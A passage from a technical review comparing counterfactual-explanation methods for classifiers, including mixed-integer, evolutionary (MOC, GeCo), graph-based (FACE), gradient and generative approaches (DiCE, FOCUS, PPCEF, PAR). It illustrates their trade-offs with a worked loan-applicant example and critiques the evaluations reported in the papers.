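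Staying in live regions already encourages plausibility. On Adult, with networks of three sizes and 20 people for each, the standard LOF detector in scikit-learn flagged 35%, 25% and 20% of the counterfactuals from live regions as outliers. Adding a limit of 1 on LOF reduced these shares to 20%, 10% and 10%. On the FICO and German data, the detector flagged none with or without the limit. The samples are small, but the remaining outliers show the weakness of relying on a single neighbour, as DACE also does. Each met the limit with one neighbour but failed a test that uses 20 by default.

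In *S-CFE*, Sadiku, Wagner and colleagues also look for sparse counterfactuals close to the data, but they leave the plausibility term non-linear and minimise it with a gradient-based method.

### What makes each programme grow

The methods differ most in what determines the number of extra binary variables.

| Method | Plausibility condition | Extra binary variables |
|---|---|---|
| DACE | 1-LOF in the cost | One per data point |
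| Tsiourvas and colleagues | Limit on 1-LOF | One per data point |
| OCEAN | Limit on isolation depth | One per level of each isolation tree |
| LiCE | SPN likelihood, as a threshold or in the cost | One per histogram bin and one per child of each sum node |
| PROPLACE | Hull of the factual and k neighbours | None |

For 7,500 data points, DACE adds 7,500 binary variables, while an isolation forest of 100 trees with eight levels each adds 800. An SPN that divides the data into 20 groups, with ten numerical features and ten bins per feature, adds 2,000 for the bins and 20 for the sum node. If the amount of data doubles, DACE's number doubles, while the others stay the same if the forest and the SPN stay the same size. PROPLACE's region adds only k + 1 continuous variables, but each shifted network on its list adds a full copy of the classifier's constraints.

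An SPN can grow large because the usual training algorithm keeps dividing the data into smaller groups. Němeček and colleagues prevented it from dividing groups that held less than 5% of the training data, but LiCE still often reached its time limit. A smaller network or forest makes the programme easier to solve but describes the data more crudely. Computing LOF from a sample of 20 points, as DACE does, involves a similar trade-off.

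## The case for evolutionary and other black-box search

Mixed-integer solvers need linear constraints, so DACE computed LOF with one neighbour instead of ten, and LiCE replaced the logarithm of a sum with its largest term. An evolutionary search needs neither change. It proposes candidates, scores them, keeps the best ones and repeats, so the plausibility score can be LOF with ten neighbours, the exact likelihood from an SPN or anything else a computer can calculate for a single case.

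An evolutionary search also needs only the classifier's outputs. *GeCo* (Schleich, Geng and colleagues, 2021) strictly defines a black box as a classifier available only as an oracle that takes an input and returns an outcome. Evolutionary search therefore suits outside auditors, who usually lack the white-box access that an exact solver needs. Even with full access, a linear solver cannot handle some models, such as a support vector machine with a curved boundary. According to *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026), evolutionary methods are common for tree-based models, which have no gradient to follow, and are the most popular choice for categorical features.

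In *Navigating Time's Possibilities*, Zuin and Veloso (2026) apply the same search to a model that forecasts the pressure in a food factory's vacuum system from 33 sensor variables. They ask which future readings would lead to a given pressure. Each candidate is a list of quantiles, one for every variable and time step, which separate forecasting models turn into future readings. The search minimises the distance from the target pressure, the change from the present and the negative log-likelihood of the readings. A mixed-integer programme would have to encode every one of those forecasting models. Zuin and Veloso found no strong baseline to compare with, so their results are evidence of how widely the search can be applied, but not of how well it performs.

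Evolutionary search can also spare the user from choosing weights in advance. DACE's user has to set the weight λ before seeing the trade-offs. Dandl, Molnar and colleagues (2020) argue in *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations* that such weights are hard to set beforehand and reduce many reasonable answers to one. Their method, MOC, returns a set of counterfactuals with different trade-offs and lets the user choose among them.

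### Population, mutation, crossover and selection

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a set of candidates, called the population. Each candidate is a complete case, such as an income and a debt. One round of the search, called a generation, has five steps:

1. Choose parents from the population, favouring those with good scores.
2. Combine the features of two parents into new candidates (crossover).
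3. Change some features of the new candidates at random (mutation).
4. Run the classifier on each new candidate and calculate its other scores.
5. Keep the best of the old and new candidates and discard the rest (selection).

Mixed features need no special encoding. In MOC, mutation adds random noise to a number, replaces a category with another and flips a binary feature. The user can hold features such as country of birth fixed, and MOC resets any number outside its permitted range to the nearest limit.

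The search stops after a set number of generations or when the scores stop improving. Neither rule depends on the distance to the optimum, so stopping does not show whether the search has reached the optimum or stalled short of it.

### Non-dominated sorting in MOC

MOC minimises four quantities without adding them together:

- The gap between the classifier's predicted probability and the desired range, which is zero for a valid counterfactual.
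- The Gower distance from the factual. This is an average over the features, in which a numerical change counts as a fraction of the feature's range and a changed category counts as 1.
- The number of changed features.
- The Gower distance to the nearest training point, as a measure of plausibility.

One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on all four objectives and better on at least one. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the first front. Removing them and repeating the test gives the second front, and so on. Selection fills the next population front by front. If the last front is too large for the remaining places, the algorithm prefers candidates that differ most from the others. MOC measures this difference in both the features and the objectives, so that the user gets different kinds of advice.

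The loan example uses the usual cost instead of the Gower distance, and measures plausibility as the distance to the nearest of the three accepted applicants, (36, 14), (38, 14) and (50, 10). The shortfall is how far a candidate's total score falls below 1.0. Suppose the population starts with four candidates. Crossing (48, 20) with (35, 12) gives (48, 12) and the factual, (35, 20). Mutation lowers the income in (48, 20) to 42 and raises the debt in (35, 12) to 14.

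| Income, debt | Origin | Shortfall | Cost | Features changed | Distance to data | Front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48, 20 | start | 0 | 1.3 | 1 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 35, 12 | start | 0 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 38, 20 | start | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 44, 17 | start | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 48, 12 | crossover | 0 | 2.9 | 2 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 35, 20 | crossover | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 42, 20 | mutation | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 |
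| 35, 14 | mutation | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The first front has exactly four members, so they survive, but the lender refuses two of them. The factual always stays in the first front because no other candidate has a cost of zero, and refused cases close to it are also hard to dominate. MOC therefore offers an optional penalty that ranks candidates behind all the others if their predictions are too far from the desired one. With the penalty, (42, 20) and (35, 14) survive along with two candidates from the second front.

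After one generation, the lowest-cost valid candidate is an income of 42, at a cost of 0.7. A later mutation will probably find the optimum, 41 at a cost of 0.6, but the output would not show that 41 is the lowest valid income.

The set of trade-offs contains answers that a weighted sum would miss. Six valid whole-number candidates are non-dominated: (41, 20), (41, 19), (35, 15), (36, 15), (35, 14) and (36, 14). No choice of positive weights selects (41, 19), which has a cost of 0.8, two changed features and a distance to the data of 1.3. The averages of these three measures over (41, 20) and (35, 15) are 0.8, 1 and 0.9, so at least one of those two candidates always has a lower weighted total. An exact solver can find (41, 19) by minimising the cost subject to a limit of 1.3 on the distance to the data, but it has to solve a new programme for each trade-off.

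### What MOC found

By default, MOC evolves 20 candidates for 175 generations, or about 3,500 evaluations per person. Dandl and colleagues applied it to a support vector machine trained on German Credit data. The applicant, a 22-year-old woman, wanted to borrow 5,951 over 48 months, and the model gave her a 41% probability of being a good risk. MOC returned 136 candidates, of which 82 reached the required 50%. All 82 shortened the loan, and 86% of them reduced the amount. This agreement is useful to an applicant because it suggests that the length of the loan matters most. The other 54 would still have led to a refusal, even though the search penalised them.

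Dandl and colleagues also compared MOC with three other methods on ten datasets, with ten people from each. MOC's counterfactuals dominated all of DiCE's. They did less well against those from the integer programme of Ustun and colleagues, which often stayed closer to the factual. On four of the six datasets where both methods ran, MOC dominated between 31% and 66% of the integer programme's counterfactuals. MOC also beat random search at every generation, so selection helps, but this comparison doesn't show how much room for improvement remains.

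One of their examples shows the limits of treating plausibility as one objective among four. For a woman predicted to have diabetes, two of MOC's six most useful counterfactuals lowered her plasma glucose from 120 to about 3, a level no living person has. Both also cut her number of pregnancies from 11 to 6.35. The search kept them because no other candidate dominated them. Limiting each feature to its observed range did not rule out these glucose values, because the dataset records some missing readings as 0. Holding the number of pregnancies constant and correcting the lower limit for glucose would solve both problems, but only if someone notices them first.

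### Speed and repair in GeCo

*What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026), a survey of methods for time series, identifies the many model evaluations needed in every generation as the main computational burden of evolutionary search. GeCo reduces this burden by trying small changes first. Its first generation starts from the factual and changes one feature, or one group of linked features, with 20 values tried for each. The 100 best candidates survive. Each later generation changes one more group in every survivor and crosses the best candidates whose changes are in different groups.

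GeCo ranks candidates by a single score, where distance runs from 0 to 1 and M(x′) is the classifier's output:

score = distance, if M(x′) > 0.5
score = distance + 1 + (1 − M(x′)), otherwise

Lower values are better, so every valid candidate ranks above every invalid one. This prevents refused candidates from surviving, as they can in MOC, but it requires fixed weights in the distance.

GeCo speeds up each generation in two ways. It groups candidates by which features they change and stores only those features. It also simplifies the classifier for each group in advance, a technique called partial evaluation. In the loan example, if only income changes, Tree 2 always gives 0.3 and the classifier shrinks to the test "income above 40". For random forests of 500 trees, the two techniques together made the search up to five times faster. They helped less with neural networks, because GeCo can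 simplify only the first layer of a fully connected network. Partial evaluation also requires the classifier's code, so the fastest version of GeCo is not a black-box method, although it uses the code only for speed, not to guide the search.

On a single decision tree, GeCo took less than 0.3 seconds per person on average, about 20 times faster than MACE, the logic-based method of Karimi and colleagues. On random forests, MACE averaged 30 minutes per explanation, so Schleich and colleagues left forests out of that comparison.

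GeCo enforces rules about people by repairing candidates that break them. Suppose a rule requires anyone who gains a degree to be more than four years older. If a mutation gives a 22-year-old a degree, GeCo replaces the age with a value above 26 from the data. Every candidate therefore obeys the rule, but GeCo may draw an age of 40 when 27 would do. Its default mutation never changes the same feature twice, so that candidate keeps the higher age. An exact solver would choose 27, because it chooses the degree and the age together.

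Random draws also make the answer vary between runs. With GeCo's default settings, only the first generation contains candidates that change a single feature. If income takes 1,000 equally common values in the data, the 20 draws have a 2% chance of including the best one and about a 64% chance of including one of the best 50. Two runs will therefore often give the same applicant different target incomes. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable but still arbitrary. Schleich and colleagues offer an alternative mutation that redraws changed features closer to their original values. Even the default version came close to the known optima on artificial classifiers.

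GeCo uses only values that occur in the data. If the data contained only the three accepted applicants, the lowest income above 40 would be 50, at a cost of 1.5. GeCo's best answer would then be a debt of 14 at a cost of 1.2, which is twice the true minimum. A larger dataset narrows the difference.

The comparison also shows that a failed search does not prove that no counterfactual exists. Schleich and colleagues tested a method that looks up the closest suitable case in the data and an older genetic algorithm that starts from such cases. Both returned nothing for 2.1% of people in the Adult data, yet GeCo found a counterfactual for all of them. GeCo cannot prove that no counterfactual exists either. Its published loop ends only when the best five candidates are all valid, so it would run indefinitely for a person who has no counterfactual.

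### Pareto or lexicographic selection

Doyle-Finch and Freitas (2025), in *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation*, argue that MOC should not treat validity as equal to the other objectives. They replaced its selection step with a lexicographic one, which compares candidates on the most important objective first and moves to the next if they differ by no more than 0.01. Validity always came first and plausibility last. One version put distance second and sparsity third, and the other reversed them. Both versions used the same four objectives and number of generations as MOC but returned a single answer per person.

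They also tried a stricter definition of validity. An applicant who is told to earn £50,000 and then earns £55,000 would expect approval, but a complicated model might refuse them. The stricter objective moves each changed number further in the same direction, in about ten steps, and rewards counterfactuals that stay valid. This is easy to add to an evolutionary search, which only has to call the classifier more often. A mixed-integer programme would need extra copies of the classifier's constraints.

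With five datasets, three kinds of model and two definitions of validity, there were 30 experiments of about 50 people each. These are the averages:

| | Pareto (MOC) | Lexicographic, distance second | Lexicographic, sparsity second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid answers | 45% | 94% | 94% |
| Distance from the factual | 0.042 | 0.058 | 0.061 |
| Features changed | 1.86 | 1.73 | 1.58 |
| Distance to nearest training point | 0.042 | 0.067 | 0.069 |

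The large difference in validity follows from the design. A user could remove much of it by running the classifier on MOC's answers and discarding those it still refuses.

MOC's better figures for distance and plausibility are harder to interpret because they average over everything it returned, and more than half of that was invalid. An invalid candidate can stay close to the factual and to the data because it does not have to cross the decision boundary, so the figures do not show that MOC finds more plausible counterfactuals. The difference in plausibility is also modest. With ten features, 0.025 equals a change in one numeric feature of a quarter of its range.

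Doyle-Finch and Freitas then compared the answers pair by pair. In about 90% of pairs neither answer dominated the other, while MOC's answer dominated in 8–9% and the lexicographic answer in 0.5%. When they judged the same pairs lexicographically, the lexicographic methods won 82% and 88%. Each method did better under the rule it used to select candidates.

Without a known optimum, such a study can rank methods but cannot measure how far any of them is from the best possible answer. For support vector machines on the FICO data, with the ordinary definition of validity, the lexicographic searches ended on a candidate that the model still refused for more than half of the applicants. Some of those applicants may have had no counterfactual, and the search may have missed one for others, but the study does not establish which. Each lexicographic search ran about once per person, so the results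 do not show how much the answers depend on the random seed.

### FACE: searching among real cases

A black-box method can also avoid inventing candidates. *FACE* (2019) treats the training points as the nodes of a graph and connects those that lie close together. Connections get a higher weight if they are long or pass through a region with little data. The candidates are the points that the classifier assigns to the desired class with enough confidence and that lie in a dense enough region. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, then finds the candidate whose path from the case being explained has the lowest total weight. The answer and every step on the path to it are therefore real cases.

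In the loan example, suppose the data also contain a refused applicant at (36, 17), and FACE connects points up to 1.0 apart. The path runs from (35, 20) through (36, 17) to the accepted applicant at (36, 14). Its length is 1.3, compared with 0.6 for raising income to 41, but every point on it is an applicant in the data. Without the refused applicant, the factual has no neighbour within 1.0 and FACE finds no path. The shortest-path search is exact within the graph, so a failure proves only that the graph contains no route.

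*Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) points out that setting that limit low follows the data more closely but excludes people in sparse regions, including any group that the data under-represent. Memory is also a constraint. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) used an implementation that stores an entry for every pair of points, so its experiments used only a sample of the data, as DACE's did.

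### P²CE: proof without the classifier's code

de Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2026), in *P2CE*, combine black-box access with branch and bound. Their algorithm gives each feature a list of possible changes, smallest first, and builds candidates by settling one feature at a time. It abandons a partial candidate if any of these conditions holds:

- A counterfactual it has already found is at least as good on every cost.
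- The candidate changes more features than the user allows.
- No way of completing the candidate can reach the classifier's threshold.
- An isolation forest already marks the candidate as an outlier, whatever values the remaining features take.

The third condition needs an upper bound on the classifier's output. If the output only rises or only falls with each feature, and the user knows which, one call to the classifier gives this bound. The algorithm sets every unsettled feature to its most favourable value and reads the result. In the loan example, the total never falls when income rises or debt falls. Suppose the applicant can raise income to at most 40 and cut debt to no less than 16. The classifier gives (40, 16) a total of 0.5, which proves, without any knowledge of its trees, that this applicant has no counterfactual.

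For other models, P²CE estimates the bound with SHAP, a method that divides a model's output for one case into a contribution φᵢ from each feature. The contributions add up to the difference between that output and the average output. With sums over the unsettled features, the bound is:

f(x) − Σᵢ φᵢ(x) + Σᵢ max φᵢ + R

The formula replaces each unsettled feature's current contribution with the largest one seen in the data. The residual R is the amount by which the settled features' contributions change when the unsettled features change. P²CE cannot calculate R without the best completion, so it relies on R being small.

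R can be large when features interact. Suppose a lender's score is 1 for people who have both a job and a guarantor and 0 for everyone else, and the four combinations are equally common, so the average score is 0.25. For an applicant with a job but no guarantor, SHAP gives the job a contribution of 0.125 and the missing guarantor −0.375, which brings the score to 0. For someone with both, each contributes 0.375. If the job is held fixed and only the guarantor can change, the estimate of the applicant's highest possible score without R is 0 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 0.75, but the true maximum is 1. With a threshold of 0.8, P²CE without R would discard the only counterfactual and report that none exists. R makes up the missing 0.25, which arises because the job's own contribution rises from 0.125 to 0.375 once the applicant has a guarantor.

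P²CE's guarantee without white-box access therefore has four conditions. It covers only the listed changes, so a finer list may contain a better answer. The costs must never fall when a change grows, which rules out DACE's Mahalanobis distance. The bound on the output must never be too low, which holds for monotone models but not for the SHAP estimate. The outlier test may reject a partial candidate only if every completion would fail.

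A simpler way to keep the guarantee for any model is to drop the bound on the output and try more candidates. With ten features, ten values for each and at most three changes, there are about 91,000 combinations. MAPOCAM, the earlier algorithm that P²CE extends, does this for neural networks. On a dataset of Taiwanese credit card holders with three costs, MAPOCAM took 119 seconds per person and P²CE took 0.8. Their answers were close in quality, with a hypervolume (the share of the space of possible costs that the answers dominate) of 0.41 for MAPOCAM and 0.39 for P²CE. De Oliveira and colleagues attribute the difference partly to errors in the SHAP estimate and partly to P²CE's outlier filter. Outliers made up 11% of MAPOCAM's answers and 1% of P²CE's, according to a stronger variant of the isolation forest that P²CE uses.

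De Oliveira and colleagues also ran P²CE without its outlier test on partial candidates, using logistic regression, which meets the monotonicity condition. The outlier test should save time without changing the answer, so both versions should reach the same minimum cost. They did on two datasets, but on Adult the average cost was 0.171 with the test and 0.183 without it. The paper does not explain this difference, which raises doubt about whether both versions always find the minimum.

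## The case for gradient and generative methods

MOC needs thousands of evaluations per person because it changes features at random, with no information about which changes raise the classifier's score. For a neural network, the gradient provides this information by giving the rate at which the score changes with each feature. Calculating it takes only a few times as long as running the network, however many features there are.

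The time per step therefore grows roughly in proportion to the size of the network, whereas an exact solver may need a binary variable for every ReLU unit. Wachter and colleagues point out that researchers already solve this problem for some of the largest image classifiers when they compute adversarial perturbations, the smallest changes to an image that alter its label. These are counterfactuals with a different distance measure. The plausibility score only has to be differentiable, so it can be a neural network that models the data. A network can also learn to produce counterfactuals directly, which leaves little computation for each new applicant.

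Adversarial perturbations also illustrate the main weakness of this approach, which is that a fast search for the nearest counterfactual can end away from the real data points unless something keeps it near them. Wachter and colleagues suggest that these barely visible perturbations work because the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images.

### Wachter's loss and the update of λ

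Wachter and colleagues keep raising λ in their loss, λ(f(x′) − y′)² + cost(x, x′), because the score normally doesn't hit the target exactly at any finite λ.

Suppose a lender uses a smooth score instead of trees. The applicant with an income of 35 scores 0.5, each extra thousand adds 0.1, and the target is 1.0. Let s be the size of the change, measured as the rise in thousands divided by 10. The score is then 0.5 + s, and the loss is λ(s − 0.5)² + s. For λ above 1, the loss is smallest at s = 0.5 − 1/(2λ).

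| λ | Income | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 37.5 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 39.5 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 39.95 | 0.995 |

The score always falls short of the target by 1/(2λ), so the user has to accept a tolerance or aim slightly past the lender's threshold. A high λ shrinks this gap but makes the search harder. In this example, plain gradient descent diverges if its step size exceeds 1/λ, a one-dimensional version of the narrow valley problem Russell describes.

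A hinge penalty avoids the shortfall because it falls to zero at the target. If the loss is λ · max(0.5 − s, 0) + s, any λ above 1 puts the minimum exactly at an income of 40. Most later methods use some form of hinge.

### DiCE's diversity term

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, extended the loss to a set of k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ. Their method, DiCE, minimises:

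(1/k) Σᵢ hinge(cᵢ) + (λ₁/k) Σᵢ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K), where Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ))

The determinant of K measures diversity. For two counterfactuals at a distance d from each other, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + d)². In the original loan example, two counterfactuals with incomes of 41 and 42 and the debt unchanged are 0.1 apart, which gives a determinant of 0.17. One that changes only the income, to 41, and one that changes only the debt, to 15, are 1.6 apart, which gives 0.85. With DiCE's default weights, λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1, the distance and diversity terms add up to 0.15 for the first pair and −0.45 for the second. Lower is better, so DiCE ranks the second pair higher, and the applicant gets two different routes.

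The hinge loss is zero once the network's raw output reaches 1, which corresponds to a probability of 73%. A squared loss with a target of 1 would keep pushing the probability towards certainty, which requires larger changes to the input. DiCE's loss still pushes past the 50% threshold, so its counterfactuals have a safety margin but lie further from the original input than necessary.

Gradient descent needs continuous variables, so DiCE lets each 0–1 column of a category take any value in between and adds a penalty that pushes the columns to sum to 1. At the end it picks the largest column, which can change the classifier's decision. To make the answers sparse, DiCE then undoes small changes to numerical features one at a time while the decision holds.

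Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on 500 people from each of four datasets. Nearly all of its counterfactuals were valid, even when they requested ten per person. Running Wachter's method from several random starts often gave duplicates. For linear classifiers, they compared DiCE with Russell's integer programme, which never found more than four counterfactuals for anyone in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. On two of the other datasets, DiCE's sets were closer to the factual on average. Russell's first answer is optimal, but his procedure forbids changes used in earlier answers, so later ones are probably further from the factual.

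DiCE's loss has no term for the data distribution. For an unmarried 22-year-old woman with a high-school education, one DiCE counterfactual for a higher predicted income was a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. Users can fix features or limit their ranges, and Mothilal and colleagues propose filtering out answers that break causal rules, but neither step ensures that the remaining combinations are common in the data. DiCE is still a standard baseline, for example in *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026).

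Gradient search is also not always fast. Němeček and colleagues measured median times of 18 to 145 seconds per person for the gradient version of DiCE, which can take up to 5,000 steps, and 0.8 to 1.6 seconds for their mixed-integer programme without a likelihood model. But their networks had hidden layers of only 20 and 10 units, and the argument from scale is about networks far too large for a solver.

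### Smoothing a tree ensemble

Gradient search fails on a tree ensemble because the score is a step function. In the loan example, raising income from 35 to 36 leaves the score at 0.5, so the gradient is zero. The only nonzero gradient in Wachter's loss then comes from the distance term, which pulls the search back to the factual.

*FOCUS* replaces each split with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function. Instead of sending an applicant entirely to one side of a threshold θ, the smoothed tree sends this share to the upper side:

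1 / (1 + exp(−σ(x − θ)))

The share reaching a leaf is the product of the shares along its path, and the tree's score is the average of its leaves' scores, weighted by those shares. *FOCUS* also replaces the final choice of the highest-scoring class with a softmax, which is smooth.

The parameter σ sets how steep the steps are. With σ = 0.5 and an income of 35, Tree 1 gives a weight of 7.6% to the branch above its threshold of 40. Its smoothed score is 0.238 instead of 0.2, and it rises by about 0.018 for each extra thousand of income, which gives the search a direction. With σ = 5, the smoothed tree is almost identical to the original at this income, but the slope is below one ten-billionth, too small to guide the search.

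A low σ makes the smoothed model inaccurate. At an income of 41 and a debt of 20, its total with σ = 0.5 is only 0.85, although the original ensemble gives 1.0 and approves. *FOCUS* therefore checks the decision with the original ensemble, and the term that pushes for a new decision stays active only while that ensemble still refuses. Once it approves, only the distance term remains, and the search moves back towards the factual. In the experiments, the average distance rose until everyone had a counterfactual and then fell.

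*FOCUS* found a valid counterfactual for every person in all 42 experiments, which covered four datasets, three kinds of tree model and several distances. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the authors chose σ and the other settings to give everyone in the test set a valid counterfactual. They also removed categorical features and imposed no rules about what a person can change.

The comparison with DACE has similar limits. *FOCUS* produced closer counterfactuals, measured by Mahalanobis distance, in five of the six settings where DACE ran. But DACE also minimises the local outlier factor, which the comparison did not measure. DACE could not run on the other six models because they exceeded the size limit of the free version of CPLEX, so these failures do not show whether DACE could handle them with the full version.

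### Searching a learned space

Instead of penalising implausible answers, a method can search a space in which most points correspond to plausible cases. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, did this with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a case x into a short list of numbers z, called its latent representation, and the decoder turns z back into a case. Their method, C-CHVAE, looks for the smallest shift that changes the decision:

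minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(decoder(z + δ)) = y′

The decoder takes the fixed features as input and generates only those that can change. A person's sex, for example, stays the same but influences which changes count as typical. Each feature has its own type of distribution, such as one for counts or one for categories. The search needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works for tree-based classifiers.

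Suppose the latent representation is a single number z and the decoder has learned that income rises as debt falls. It returns an income of 30 + 5z and a debt of 20 − 2z, both rounded to whole thousands, and the encoder places the applicant at z = 1. As z rises, the first case the lender approves has an income of 41 and a debt of 16. Both features move in the usual direction, but the cost is 1.4, compared with 0.6 for raising income alone.

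The example also shows that a small latent shift can come with a larger change for the applicant. Even with no shift, the decoder returns a debt of 18 instead of the true 20. Pawelczyk and colleagues see the lack of a hand-made distance as an advantage, since it is hard to say how far apart two occupations are. Their experiments suggest that counterfactuals closer to the data are harder to reach, in that they require larger percentile shifts.

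### Likelihood from normalising flows

Unlike a variational autoencoder, a normalising flow gives the exact likelihood of a case under the model, because its steps are reversible:

log p(x) = log p(z) − Σₖ log |det(∂fₖ/∂zₖ₋₁)|

The determinants measure how much each step stretches the space. If income is 40 + 10z and z follows a standard bell curve, the density of income is the density of z divided by 10. A neural network can learn many such steps, including curved ones, so the user does not have to choose a number of clusters, as they would with a Gaussian mixture.

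*CeFlow* (2023) searches a flow's latent space. Reversing the flow's steps recovers the original case exactly, which removes the reconstruction error in the example above. *CeFlow* reports more stable counterfactuals and shorter generation times, and suggests that this exactness is the likely reason.

Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*, search among the original features instead. Their method, PPCEF, starts at the factual and uses gradient descent to minimise:

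dist(x, x′) + λ [max(0.5 + ε − P(y′ | x′), 0) + max(δ − p(x′ | y′), 0)]

P is the classifier's probability for the desired class and p is the flow's density for that class. The threshold δ is the median density of the training data, similar to LiCE's median threshold. Both penalties are hinges, so with a large enough λ the minimum can satisfy both constraints exactly, but gradient descent may still stop at a local minimum. PPCEF processes many people in one batch, which suits graphics processors.

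The density penalty is almost flat far from the data, where a slope would help the search most. For a standard normal distribution, the density six units from the centre is 6 × 10⁻⁹, and its slope there is about 4 × 10⁻⁸. The log-density has a slope of 6 at the same point, so a penalty on the log-likelihood, like the one in the consensus-driven method described earlier, avoids the problem.

### PAR: a trained generator

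These methods still run a separate search for each applicant. Sabu, S and Krishnan (2026), in *PAR*, train a neural network to do most of the work in advance. They start from a different problem:

maximise log p⁺(x′) subject to f(x′) = 1 and x′ ∈ F(x)

Here p⁺ is the distribution of accepted cases, and F(x) is the set of cases that are within a distance limit of x and obey the rules about what can change. PAR looks for the most likely case in F(x), whereas LiCE can look for the closest case that meets a likelihood threshold. Without the distance limit, PAR would give the same answer to every applicant with the same fixed features and rules.

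PAR first divides numerical features into bins with roughly equal numbers of people, so that every feature is categorical. An answer therefore gives a range, such as an income between 40 and 45. Sabu and colleagues train a classifier on the binned data and fit two sum-product networks, one to accepted cases and one to refused cases.

The generator then outputs a score, called a logit, for every category of every changeable feature. Its inputs are the fixed features, the applicant's likelihood among accepted cases, and a summary of the distances and likelihoods of the nearest accepted cases. The applicant's income and debt are not among the inputs, which may be why the raw answers change many features.

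The training loss penalises refusals, low likelihood among accepted cases, high likelihood among refused ones, and indecision between categories. It also penalises changing more features than a set budget. The budget ignores the size of a change, so changing income to 41 or to 141 counts as one change either way.

These penalties encourage the desired properties but do not guarantee them. On German Credit, 93% of the counterfactuals generated with the full loss were valid before local search. The share fell to 20% without the two likelihood terms and to 5% without the validity term.

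PAR strictly enforces rules about how people can change, because it masks the logits before choosing feature values. If age cannot fall, PAR gives every lower age category a very large negative logit, which makes its probability practically zero. When a rule links two features, PAR scores them jointly. Suppose a person can gain a degree only by growing older, and the logits are 1 for staying the same age, 0 for growing older, 2 for a degree and 0 for no degree. Choosing each feature separately would give a degree at the same age, which breaks the rule. PAR adds the logits for each pair, sets the forbidden pair to minus infinity, and picks the pair with the highest remaining total, which is a degree at an older age with a total of 2. If age is fixed, the mask also rules out gaining a degree.

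This enforces the rules exactly without a solver, but the table of combinations grows quickly. A rule that links five features with ten categories each would need 100,000 entries. The classifier's decision depends on every feature, so PAR cannot mask refusals in the same way.

PAR then runs a local search. If the generator's answer is valid, PAR restores features to their original values one at a time, starting with the smallest changes, as long as the answer stays valid. In the loan example, an answer of (41, 15) could end as (41, 20) at a cost of 0.6 or as (35, 15) at a cost of 1.0, depending on which feature the search restores first. If the generator's answer is invalid, PAR first tries every change to a single feature within the budget. If none works, it returns an invalid answer.

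Sabu and colleagues acknowledge that a new set of fixed features requires retraining, whereas a mixed-integer programme needs only an extra constraint.

### PAR against LiCE

Sabu and colleagues compared PAR with LiCE on the three datasets that Němeček and colleagues used. For likelihood, distance and features changed, lower numbers are better.

| Data and method | Valid | Negative log-likelihood | Distance | Features changed | Median seconds |
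|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, LiCE | 92% | 12.9 | 1.68 | 2.9 | 17.7 |
| Adult, PAR | 94% | 11.8 | 9.23 | 4.8 | 0.195 |
| Adult, PAR with local search | 98% | 11.3 | 6.43 | 3.3 | 1.13 |
| German Credit, LiCE | 99% | 29.5 | 0.47 | 1.2 | 2.93 |
| German Credit, PAR | 95% | 18.2 | 10.49 | 6.9 | 0.092 |
| German Credit, PAR with local search | 100% | 18.9 | 6.00 | 3.6 | 1.02 |
| Give Me Some Credit, LiCE | 6% | 27.4 | 15.21 | 5.2 | 122.5 |
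| Give Me Some Credit, PAR | 86% | 17.0 | 11.86 | 4.7 | 0.209 |
| Give Me Some Credit, PAR with local search | 99% | 15.1 | 6.28 | 2.2 | 1.26 |

PAR's speed advantage over LiCE is real. Sabu and colleagues copied LiCE's times from the earlier paper, so the two methods ran on different computers, but hardware is unlikely to explain a 90-fold difference on Adult. The times exclude training, which a lender could spread over many applicants. Adding local search removes much of the advantage, because PAR then takes 1.0 to 1.3 seconds, about as long as the exact programme without a likelihood model. That programme proves that its answer is the closest but does not require it to be likely.

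The likelihoods are not comparable because Sabu and colleagues scored each method with its own density model, PAR's on binned data and LiCE's on the original features. Suppose incomes are spread evenly over a range scaled to run from 0 to 1. The density at any income is 1, and its logarithm is 0. If the incomes are instead grouped into ten equal bins, each bin has a probability of 0.1, and its logarithm is −2.3. With ten such features, the two scores for the same person would differ by 23. The gap of 11 on German Credit is therefore no evidence that PAR's answers are more plausible.

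Validity has the same problem, because PAR's answers only have to change the decision of a classifier trained on binned data. A lender whose model uses exact incomes would have to pick a value from each range and check it. Sabu and colleagues also report that PAR's answers keep higher scores than LiCE's when the classifier changes. This is unsurprising, since Němeček and colleagues set LiCE's validity margin to only 0.0001, and they could increase it without a new method.

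The distances are also hard to interpret. For LiCE on Adult, Němeček and colleagues reported an average of 9.7, while Sabu and colleagues reported 1.68. The difference is too large to be explained by Sabu and colleagues testing only refused cases. If four-fifths of Němeček and colleagues' sample were refused cases, as other methods' success rates suggest, the rest would need an average distance of about 44, yet the standard deviation they reported was 6.6. The two papers probably calculate distance differently. The number of changed features depends less on such choices, and it also favours LiCE on Adult and German Credit.

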